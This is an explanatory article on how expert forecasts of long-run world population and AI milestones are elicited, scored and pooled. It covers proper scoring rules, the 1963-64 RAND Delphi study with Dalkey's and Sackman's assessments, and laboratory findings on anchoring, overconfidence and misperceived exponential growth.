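# Expert forecasts of long-run population and AI impact: how they are elicited, calibrated and read

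## What an expert is asked for, and how the answer is scored

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their uncertain beliefs as numbers. Governments, companies and researchers use it when they need a figure for something that nobody can measure yet, such as the number of people alive in 2100 or 2300, the year in which machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or the growth of the American economy if AI improves very fast. Researchers have used it for both population and automation since 1963–64, when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked one panel of experts about both. Most organisers now ask for several numbers with probabilities attached, rather than a single best guess, so that the answer shows how sure the expert is and can be scored once the outcome is known.

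### Why these quantities are hard to forecast

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but a demographer aged 40 in 2026 would have to live to 114 to compare a forecast for 2100 with the count. During a career, the demographer can only see other forecasts change. In July 2024 the United Nations expected world population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to around 10.2 billion by the end of the century. The end-of-century figure was 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). A revision that large is a reason to avoid narrow ranges, but it doesn't show which forecast for 2100 is right.

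Each AI milestone happens only once, which makes it hard to check how well someone forecasts them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it has not arrived. A forecaster may do well on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a stated test score by next year, and still do badly on long-term, vaguely defined ones.

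People also disagree about what would count. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for full automation of labor, when every occupation could be fully automated, was 2116, which is 69 years later even though the two milestones sound similar.

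Forecasts of economic growth can be checked against annual statistics, but the interesting ones are conditional, so they can be scored only if the condition is met. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how fast US output would grow if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario an average probability of 14%, which implies an 86% chance that nobody will be able to check their answers.

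### From three answers to a curve

Organisers usually elicit a whole probability distribution by asking an expert for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the expert's probability lies. For example, an expert whose 10% quantile for world population is 8 billion sees a one in ten chance of a smaller figure. The 50% quantile is the median. Organisers often ask for the 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% quantiles, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Karger and colleagues asked for the 10, 50 and 90% quantiles.

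The organiser can also reverse the question by naming a value and asking for its probability. For an AI milestone, the organiser can ask either how likely it is to be reached by a given year or by what year it will have a given probability of being reached. People answer the two wordings differently.

Next a statistician fits a curve to the expert's answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a widely used interview procedure, the statistician usually does this by least squares, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). This means picking the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from those answers. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that the framework's software draws the curve immediately and offers several families, such as the normal (a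 symmetrical bell) and the log-normal (a bell with a longer upper tail).

In an invented example, an expert gives 8, 10 and 12.5 billion as the 10, 50 and 90% quantiles for world population in 2100. The upper answer is 1.25 times the median and the median is 1.25 times the lower answer, so a log-normal curve passes through all three points exactly. The curve implies a 29% chance of more than 11 billion people and a 1% chance of more than 15 billion, though the expert stated neither.

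That 1% depends partly on which curve is fitted to the expert's answers. A normal curve fitted to the same three answers by least squares comes within 0.2 billion of them, a difference few experts would notice or mind, yet it gives only a 0.3% chance of more than 15 billion. The expert's answers determine the middle of a fitted distribution, but its far tails depend largely on the choice of curve. This is one reason to show experts the fitted result and let them object.

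Forecasts of dates can also be misread. Suppose an expert gives an AI milestone a 20% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 (again invented). The remaining 25% includes both the chance that it happens after 2100 and the chance that it never happens. A statistician who fits an ordinary curve, which must eventually reach 100%, assumes that the milestone will happen, even though the expert didn't say so.

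### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Informativeness is how narrow a forecaster's distributions are, whether or not those distributions are calibrated.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, or the reverse. For example, two demographers might each estimate the past populations of 50 countries, giving an 80% range for each, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. One gives ranges from half her best estimate to double it, and 40 of the 50 contain the truth. That is exactly 80%, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her ranges are of almost no use to a planner. The other gives ranges a few per cent wide, and only 15 contain the truth. He is highly informative but badly overconfident.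 Statisticians usually want forecasters to make their ranges as narrow as they can while staying calibrated. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) quotes a 2007 proposal for this goal, "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration".

It took 50 countries to tell these two people apart because a single outcome can't show whether someone is well calibrated. If world population in 2100 turns out to be 13 billion, the expert who gave an 80% range of 8 to 12.5 billion will have missed, but even a calibrated expert misses an 80% range one time in five. Some organisers therefore also ask their experts questions that the organisers already know the answers to, and compute a calibration score from those, as Roger Cooke's method does.

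### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces these rules to meteorology, where they summarized how well probabilistic forecasts had done. Economists later adopted them to elicit people's beliefs. In the versions below, a lower score is better and zero is perfect.

The Brier score, from 1950, is the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

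$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that world population will exceed 10 billion in 2100. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

The logarithmic score, from 1952, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

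On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who said 70% gets −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the population exceeds 10 billion and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic score penalizes errors made with near certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who said 99% and was wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, twice the 0.49 of someone who said 70% and was wrong, but a logarithmic score of 4.61, almost four times as high as 1.20. Someone who said 100% and was wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

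Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what he or she believes. If a forecaster believes 70%, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. If the score were instead the plain, unsquared distance from the outcome, stating 70% would give an expected 0.42 and claiming certainty 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by claiming a certainty he or she doesn't have. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) discusses a milder defect in rules that only check whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. The forecaster gains nothing by lying under such a rule, but 51% and 99% earn the same score, so there is no reason to be careful.

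The Brier score also splits into a calibration part and a part that *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls refinement, which measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose five of ten questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, all of it from poor sorting. A second forecaster says 100% on five questions, of which four come true, and 0% on the other five, of which one comes true. She is overconfident, but she is still the better forecaster, with a lower score of 0.20, made up of 0.04 for miscalibration and 0.16 for imperfect sorting. Her error is also easier to fix. Replacing her 100% and 0% with 80% and 20% would lower her score to 0.16, while replacing the first forecaster's 50% with any other number would not improve the score.

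A raw score needs a baseline for comparison. For an event that happens one year in ten, a person who says 10% every year gets an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything else. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) therefore divides a forecast's Brier score by the score of this constant forecast. Weather services have the long-run frequencies to do this, but no such frequency exists for the arrival of an AI milestone, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute.

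When the expert has given quantiles, the natural tool is the quantile score, also known as the pinball score. For a quantile at level $\tau$ (0.9 for the 90% quantile), a stated value $q$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{Pinball} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

The invented expert above gave 12.5 billion as the 90% quantile. If 13 billion people are alive in 2100, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 12 billion are alive, the forecast misses by the same amount in the other direction, but the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The rule weights the two misses differently because the truth should exceed a 90% quantile only one time in ten.

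An expert's total score is the sum of the scores for each quantile. If the outcome is 10.2 billion, the expert's 8, 10 and 12.5 score 0.22 + 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.55. A rival who said 9.5, 9.8 and 10 would score 0.45 and win, since lower is better. If the outcome is 12 billion, the expert scores 1.45 and the rival 3.15. A narrow range improves the score slightly if it is nearly right but worsens it much more if it is far off.

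Another score applies to a whole fitted curve. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains it as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For a population forecast, this means scoring the probability that the population is below 9 billion, below 9.1 billion, and so on.

### Spread within experts and spread between them

A panel's forecasts involve two kinds of uncertainty, because each expert is unsure and the experts also disagree with one another. A single published range can hide how much of the uncertainty comes from each.

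Take two invented experts on world population in 2100, each with a normal curve. Expert A expects 9 billion with a standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's width) of 0.5 billion. Expert B expects 12 billion with a standard deviation of 1 billion. The simplest way to pool them is to average their probabilities. A gives a 98% chance to fewer than 10 billion people and B gives it 2%, so the pool gives it 50%. Do this at every value and a pooled distribution results. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, follows a formula that *An optimal method to combine results from different experiments* (2009) sets out:

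$$\text{pooled variance} = \frac{\text{variance}_A + \text{variance}_B}{2} + \frac{(\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B)^2}{4}$$

Here the pool's variance is 0.625 + 2.25 = 2.875. The first term is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second, 78% of the total, is their disagreement. Two experts who both expected 10.5 billion with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion would produce a pool with nearly the same mean and variance. Finding out who has the better argument would help a great deal with A and B, but not at all with the pair who agree.

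The other basic rule is to average the quantiles. A's 10% quantile is 8.36 billion and B's is 10.72, so the pooled 10% quantile is 9.54, and likewise for every other level. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes the first rule as averaging vertically on a graph of the two curves and the second as averaging horizontally, and proposes slanted compromises. The same two experts, pooled both ways, give this:

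| | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Median | 10.0 billion | 10.5 billion |
| Standard deviation | 1.70 billion | 0.75 billion |
| 80% range | 8.6 to 12.8 billion | 9.5 to 11.5 billion |
| Chance of 10 to 11 billion | 8% | 50% |

In the last row, A gives the band from 10 to 11 billion a 2% chance and B gives it 14%, but averaging their quantiles gives it about 50%. Averaging probabilities keeps two humps, one for each expert, while averaging the quantiles of two normal curves always yields another normal curve, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows. The choice of averaging rule can therefore create or hide a cluster of opinion.

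The gap tends to be smaller with real panels, but it doesn't vanish. Karger and colleagues pooled their economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 under rapid AI progress in two ways. Taking the median of each quantile separately, which is similar to quantile averaging, gave an 80% range of 1.2 to 5.5% a year. Fitting a curve to each economist's answers and averaging the probabilities gave 1.21 to 6.42%. The low ends hardly differ, but the second method's high end is almost a percentage point higher because a minority of the economists expects very fast growth and only that method reflects their view.

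Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two rules on forecasts of output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel, and found that averaging quantiles gave better forecasts. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, which draws on 49 studies of expert judgment, is much less favorable to averaging quantiles. The averaged quantiles were the most informative option but had worse statistical accuracy. A test at the 5% level would reject them as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, whereas chance alone would produce two or three rejections.

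The second body of evidence is probably the better guide to forecasts for 2100. Professional inflation forecasters learn within a year or two whether their ranges were too narrow, but long-range forecasters do not. If every panel member's range is too narrow, the average of their quantiles will tend to be too narrow as well. Averaging probabilities instead produces too wide a range when the experts are well calibrated, but this is unlikely to be a problem for a panel on the year 2100.

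*Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* starts from the observation that combining forecasts should help only when the forecasters bracket the truth, with some too high and some too low. If two experts give medians of 9 and 12 billion and the truth is 10, they miss by 1.5 billion on average, while the midpoint misses by only 0.5. If they say 9 and 9.5 and the truth is 12, the midpoint misses by 2.75 billion, the same as the experts' average miss. Averaging therefore doesn't help when a shared mistaken assumption, about birth rates or AI for example, puts all the experts on the same side of the truth.

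## The RAND panel of 1963–64: population and automation in one survey

In its survey of 1963–64, RAND used what it called the Delphi method. The organisers sent each panel four rounds of questions and told the members between rounds how the whole panel had answered, so that they could revise their answers before the organisers pooled them. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer had first tried the method at RAND in the early 1950s, when they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968) reports that the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the fifth.

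The 1963–64 survey was the first to apply the method to long-range forecasting. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half worked for RAND as staff or consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The median member of the war-prevention panel put the chance of a major war within ten years at 10%.

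### From a list of inventions to a "50% year"

Panel members answered separately on paper and did not learn who had given which answer. Gordon and Helmer wanted to keep persuasive speakers from swaying the others and to spare people the embarrassment of abandoning an opinion they had stated in public.

The steps are clearest in the science panel, whose members first listed inventions that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second questionnaire, each member divided their probability for each item among a series of periods, the last beginning in 2013. From these, the organisers calculated each person's "50% year", the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of having happened. For example, someone who gave 40% to the years before 1986 and 20% to 1986–97 would have a 50% year of about 1991.

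They then summarised the 50% years by their median and their lower and upper quartiles, between which half of the panel's answers lie. Because the summary used only one date from each expert, the published ranges show only how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was.

In the third questionnaire, the organisers announced a consensus on 10 of the 49 items and invited objections. They asked again about 17 of the remaining items, told the panel how opinion stood, and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. In the fourth questionnaire, they set out the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and asked for a final date.

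One of the items that went through all these steps was the control of hereditary defects:

| Questionnaire | Item, in short | Median | Quartiles | Replies from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 11 |
| Third | Chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 18 |
| Fourth | Chemical control over some hereditary defects, whether or not people accept it | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 23 |

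The range between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 20, but this may not mean the panel was reaching agreement, because both the item and the panel had changed. The item had become narrower and easier to achieve each time, and at least 12 of the 23 people who replied to the fourth questionnaire can't have replied to the second. Gordon and Helmer warned about both problems. They could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and were even less certain why the median had moved.

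The panel's final date was a good forecast. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in infants by adding a working gene to their cells. A minority of the panel had expected this to take much longer or never happen, because they thought doctors would have to treat the embryo.

### Population: too low on both dates

The population panel estimated future birth and death rates. The organisers used these to calculate a population curve for each member, then took the median of the curves for each year. The medians were 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100, though Gordon and Helmer said there was no consensus on any development as far ahead as 2100.

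The world's actual population was about 4.8 billion in 1984 and a little over 6.1 billion in 2000. The panel had expected it to grow by two billion between 1963 and 2000, but it grew by about three billion. It passed 8 billion in November 2022, 78 years earlier than the panel had forecast.

Gordon and Helmer plotted an extrapolation of the past trend and found that the panel's upper quartile lay below it throughout, so at least three quarters of the members expected slower growth. They were surprised by how confidently the panel expected the curve to begin levelling off within a generation.

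The questionnaires gave the current birth rate as 36 per thousand and the death rate as 19, which implies growth of 1.7% a year. At that rate, the 1963 population of 3.1 billion would have grown to roughly 4.4 billion in 1984 and 5.8 billion in 2000. Both figures are too low, though closer than the panel's forecasts. So the panel's error came partly from starting figures that understated how fast the population was already growing, and partly from expecting growth to slow too soon.

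The members discussed their reasons. Brown reports that those with low population estimates cited the spread of birth control, rising prosperity and better education in poor countries, as well as war and disease. Those with high estimates expected medicine to lower death rates and many people to reject birth control. Gordon and Helmer judged the acceptance of birth control the hardest of these factors to predict, because the answers on it varied most. They also wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic if it had examined its reasons for another round or two.

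This was also one of the smallest panels. Its members returned 12, 7, 10 and 13 questionnaires in the four rounds, and more than half of them replied only once. Gordon and Helmer therefore thought it meaningless to measure how far the panel's opinions had converged. They noted, however, that the population curves from the first and last answers hardly differed, so the feedback did not correct the error.

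### Automation: clever machines by 1990

The automation panel's best-known forecast began as a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. At least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers replaced it with a testable question about when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added that "understanding" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

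No machine in 1990 or 2000 came close. Programs that could sensibly answer a wide range of printed questions, including ones with diagrams, arrived only in the early 2020s, so the median forecast was at least 30 years too early, however one interprets their IQ scores. Those scores are hard to interpret because psychologists designed the tests for people and the questions may have been in a program's training data.

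Other forecasts of broad abilities were also too early. Gordon and Helmer listed the automation items in order of median date, which places two of them between 1974 and 1979: automatic translation with correct grammar, and office automation that displaces a quarter of the workforce. Fluent machine translation came in the 2010s, and office automation displaced far less than a quarter of the workforce in the 1970s. The panel also expected international agreements to guarantee everyone in the world a minimum living standard, paid for by automated production. Its median date for this was 2024, and no such agreement exists.

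The panel did better on a narrow system that engineers could already have specified. It expected direct links between shops and banks to arrive in the same period, 1974 to 1979, for checking credit. Electronic networks for authorising card payments did spread in the United States in the 1970s.

The two panels' forecasts erred in opposite directions. The population panel expected growth to slow sooner than it did, while the automation panel expected machines to gain new abilities decades before they did. Applying a general rule such as "experts are too conservative" would have improved the population forecasts but made the automation forecasts worse.

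Two panels also estimated when a direct link between a person's brain and a computer would extend the person's intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". The automation panel's median was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. The medians are only ten years apart, but answers within each panel varied so widely that this closeness may be luck. People with paralysis have since controlled computers through brain implants, but these devices restore lost abilities and do not extend intelligence.

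### How far opinions converged, and how precision fell with time

Gordon and Helmer measured convergence by comparing the first and last quartile ranges of every question they asked more than once in the science, automation, space and weapons panels. The typical range shrank to five eighths of its original width. The science panel's ranges shrank most, to 60%, and the automation panel's least, to 73%.

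These figures probably overstate the effect of feedback. The organisers had changed the wording and the membership, and had also dropped some items on which the first answers were far apart. They said they could not guess whether opinions on those items would have converged.

They also found that experts disagreed more about distant events, and in a regular way. The quartile range was on average about as wide as the event was far away, with the median a third of the way along it. For an event that the median expert expected $x$ years ahead, this gives

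$$\text{quartiles} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}x \text{ and } \tfrac{5}{3}x \text{ years ahead}$$

An event with a median date of 2000, 36 years away at the time, would therefore have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

For some items, the organisers also asked for the year by which each expert was 90% confident the event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If the IQ-test machine followed the same pattern, a typical panel member was 90% sure of having it by about 2011. That is a more serious error than a median that was too early, though one item can't show that the panel was overconfident in general.

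Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous. They admitted asking for a single date for things that would develop gradually, and regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

### Dalkey's experiments on feedback

Since nobody in 1964 could check the forecasts, RAND tested the method on questions with known answers. Brown describes a small trial that year in which staff members answered almanac questions. One group received feedback over four rounds, while a control group answered twice without any. Feedback brought the first group's answers closer together, but after two rounds that group was no more accurate than the control group.

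A much larger test followed in 1968, when university students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965 (Dalkey 1969, *The Delphi Method*). The students answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The group median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51, a result that chance alone would rarely produce.

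Simply answering a second time does not explain the gain. In two experiments where groups answered again without feedback, a total of 13 medians improved and 16 got worse.

Dalkey's explanation is that people with poor first answers changed them more readily than people with good ones. In an invented example, the true answer is 10. Half the group averages 11 and keeps its answers, while the other half averages 17, so the group's mean is 14. If the second half then moves halfway towards that mean, to 15.5, the group's mean falls to 13.25. The group becomes more accurate even though the people who changed their answers were only moving towards the group's mean.

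Dalkey found that this accounted for part of the improvement. Apart from this effect, people moved somewhat further when their first answer was further from the truth, as if they had some knowledge they had not yet used. But the pull of the group's median was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

As a result, agreement grew faster than accuracy. A narrow spread among first answers suggested that the median was close to the truth, but after feedback, a spread of the same width went with a larger error. A planner who treats the final range of a Delphi study as a measure of uncertainty will therefore be too confident.

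Gordon and Helmer highly valued the exchange of reasons, which they believed protected unusual opinions. When Dalkey compared a group that exchanged reasons with one that saw only the statistics, he found that exchanging reasons did not improve accuracy. But his students were sharing opinions about almanac facts, and he left open whether new hard information would help.

In two experiments, Dalkey asked the students for three quantiles instead of one best guess, and they had no trouble giving them. When he added up the curves, the combined distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. The 1963–64 study reduced each expert's forecast to a 50% year, so if the same held for those experts, their published quartile ranges left out most of their uncertainty.

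Much of the gain in accuracy may not carry over to forecasts for 2000 or 2100. The gain depends on the people who keep their first answer being closer to the truth, which is plausible when some students half remember a fact, but an expert who refuses to change the date they predict for a thinking machine may just be stubborn. The closest test on real forecasts was Robert Campbell's, in which graduate students predicted 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Dalkey reports that the Delphi groups did better on 13 and groups using ordinary methods on 2. This is encouraging, but the students were forecasting only a few months ahead.

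### Sackman's critique: agreement or conformity?

The harshest attack on Delphi came from within RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He concluded that it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and careless selection of experts, whose opinions were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

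Gordon and Helmer had anticipated part of this in 1964. They conceded that feedback exerts social pressure, but thought it milder than the pressure of facing a majority or a prominent authority in person. They also argued that vague questions and doubtful expertise affect every other way of consulting experts at least as much. Dalkey's experiments gave their first point some support. In one, questionnaire groups beat discussion groups on 13 of 20 questions, though a margin that small could easily be chance, and the result of a second was less clear.

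Sackman was largely right about convergence, since Dalkey's data show that people moved toward the median far more than toward the true answer. But his evidence does not fully support his verdict on the method as a whole. He acknowledged that he had not surveyed all the applications, and that he was suggesting, not proving, that most Delphi results were unreliable. The small gains in accuracy that Dalkey measured are also a reason not to dismiss feedback entirely.

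Sackman asked whether organisers should publish the full spread of first-round answers. The forecasts for the IQ-test machine suggest that they should publish at least the earlier rounds. A planner who saw only the final quartiles, 1984 and 2000, would have had no warning of how long the wait might be. The quartiles one round earlier were 1985 and 2025, a range that extends into the years when programs able to read such a test appeared.

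## Biases found in the laboratory, and interviews designed to counter them

Dalkey's experiments tested how feedback changes a group's answers. Psychologists studied an earlier step, how one person arrives at a number. They found errors that run in the same direction for most people, so averaging a panel's answers doesn't remove them. They mostly asked about quantities with known values, such as distances and city populations, so that they could measure the error. From the 1970s on, analysts designed interviews to counter these errors.

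### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number already in view or to a customary assumption. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

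People also create their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one from a bag that was 50% red, although the seven draws had only a 48% chance of success. People seem to start from the 90% and stay too close to it. A forecaster can similarly overestimate the chance of an AI milestone that requires several breakthroughs, each of them likely.

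Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. The team told some participants that a quantity was above a low number and others that it was below a high one, then asked for an estimate:

| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean answer after low anchor | Mean answer after high anchor | Pull of the anchor |
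|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest, feet | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% |
| San Francisco to New York, miles | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% |

The last column is the gap between the two answers divided by the gap between the two anchors. The same calculation gives 36% for the wheel of fortune, even though the wheel's number gave no information about the United Nations. Some of the effect in the table may be reasonable, because those anchors were true limits and a person who knows little about Chicago learns something from them.

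An organiser can anchor forecasts just by mentioning a number in a question. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes an experiment in which one group was asked whether the Mississippi River was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and another whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles. The median estimate of its length was 300 miles in the first group and 1,500 miles in the second. Asking whether an AI milestone will arrive before 2040 can have the same effect. Customary assumptions can also act as anchors, as when demographers assume that birth rates will settle at the level that keeps a population constant.

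### Ranges that are too narrow

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students for quantiles of uncertain quantities. Their paper, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. One group gave 1% and 99% quantiles, so the truth should have fallen outside their limits on 2% of the questions, but it fell outside on 46%. A second group gave limits that should have excluded the truth on only 0.2% of questions, but they excluded it on 40%. The students gave much the same limits whether asked for a one-in-a-hundred extreme or a one-in-a-thousand one.

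Alpert and Raiffa then showed other groups how often they had missed and urged them to spread their extreme quantiles further apart. In two of these groups, the share of misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times what it should have been.

Many other experiments had similar results. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, reviewed the research up to 1980 and found that 20 to 50% of true values typically lay outside people's 98% ranges. Rewards for accuracy and feedback from proper scoring rules did not eliminate this overconfidence.

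Historical data did not prevent overconfidence either. In a 1973 experiment by Thomas Brown, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, with long runs of past values in front of them. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained it.

Overconfidence also grew with the time span in an experiment by Pickhardt and Wallace (1974), in which graduate students managed a simulated factory. Their 98% ranges missed 7% of the time for events one simulated day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. They evidently didn't widen their ranges enough to allow for knowing less about later days.

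Weather forecasters are the main exception. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% and 21%. But in a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, participants who forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead were badly overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the good results came from training, experience, special instructions or the choice of the next day's temperature as the quantity to forecast. Someone forecasting the year 2100 gets no daily feedback, so their calibration is probably closer to that of the business students than to that of Murphy and Winkler's forecasters.

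### Growth that compounds

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so it would reach roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half that figure.

Falling below half is easier than it sounds, since anyone who judged the yearly growth to be 2.3-fold would do so. The growth rates implied by people's answers are better evidence. For a series $y = e^{bx}$, the true yearly growth factor is $e^{b}$. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that the answers in the 1975 study fitted a factor of about

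$$e^{\beta b}, \quad \text{with } \beta \text{ typically below } 0.2$$

At β = 0.2, a person continuing the pollution series would reach only about 400.

People did not extrapolate exponential growth any better when they saw a longer series of numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reports that people did better with shrinking series, but that only about a quarter of them extrapolated those correctly.

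Some ways of presenting growth reduce these errors. In April 2020, for *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. On an ordinary scale, the estimates were too low, especially when the vertical axis left room for a much larger outbreak. On a logarithmic scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line, the estimates were close to the truth for epidemics growing by an average of 31% a day. Stating the doubling time instead of the growth rate also reduces the error, according to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*.

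An organiser can avoid the problem by asking experts only for the rate and having a computer compound it, as RAND did with birth and death rates. This prevents arithmetic errors but leaves open how long the growth will last, which matters more for forecasts of population or AI over a century.

### Scale insensitivity

An answer is scale-insensitive if it changes too little when the number, size or time span in the question changes a great deal. Researchers also call this scope insensitivity or scope neglect. In the standard example, a survey published in 1993 in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for covers to keep migratory birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78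 and $88.

Daniel Kahneman argues that people imagine a single bird covered in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel. The number of birds adds little to the image, so it has little effect on the amount.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists disagreed about whether courts could use surveys of this kind to set damages. Exxon funded the bird study, and Michael Hanemann, who had worked for Alaska's side, criticised it in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). The questionnaire had also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of their population, so a person who paid attention to these shares would have seen three small numbers. Hanemann also objected that the interviewers had recruited people in shopping malls.

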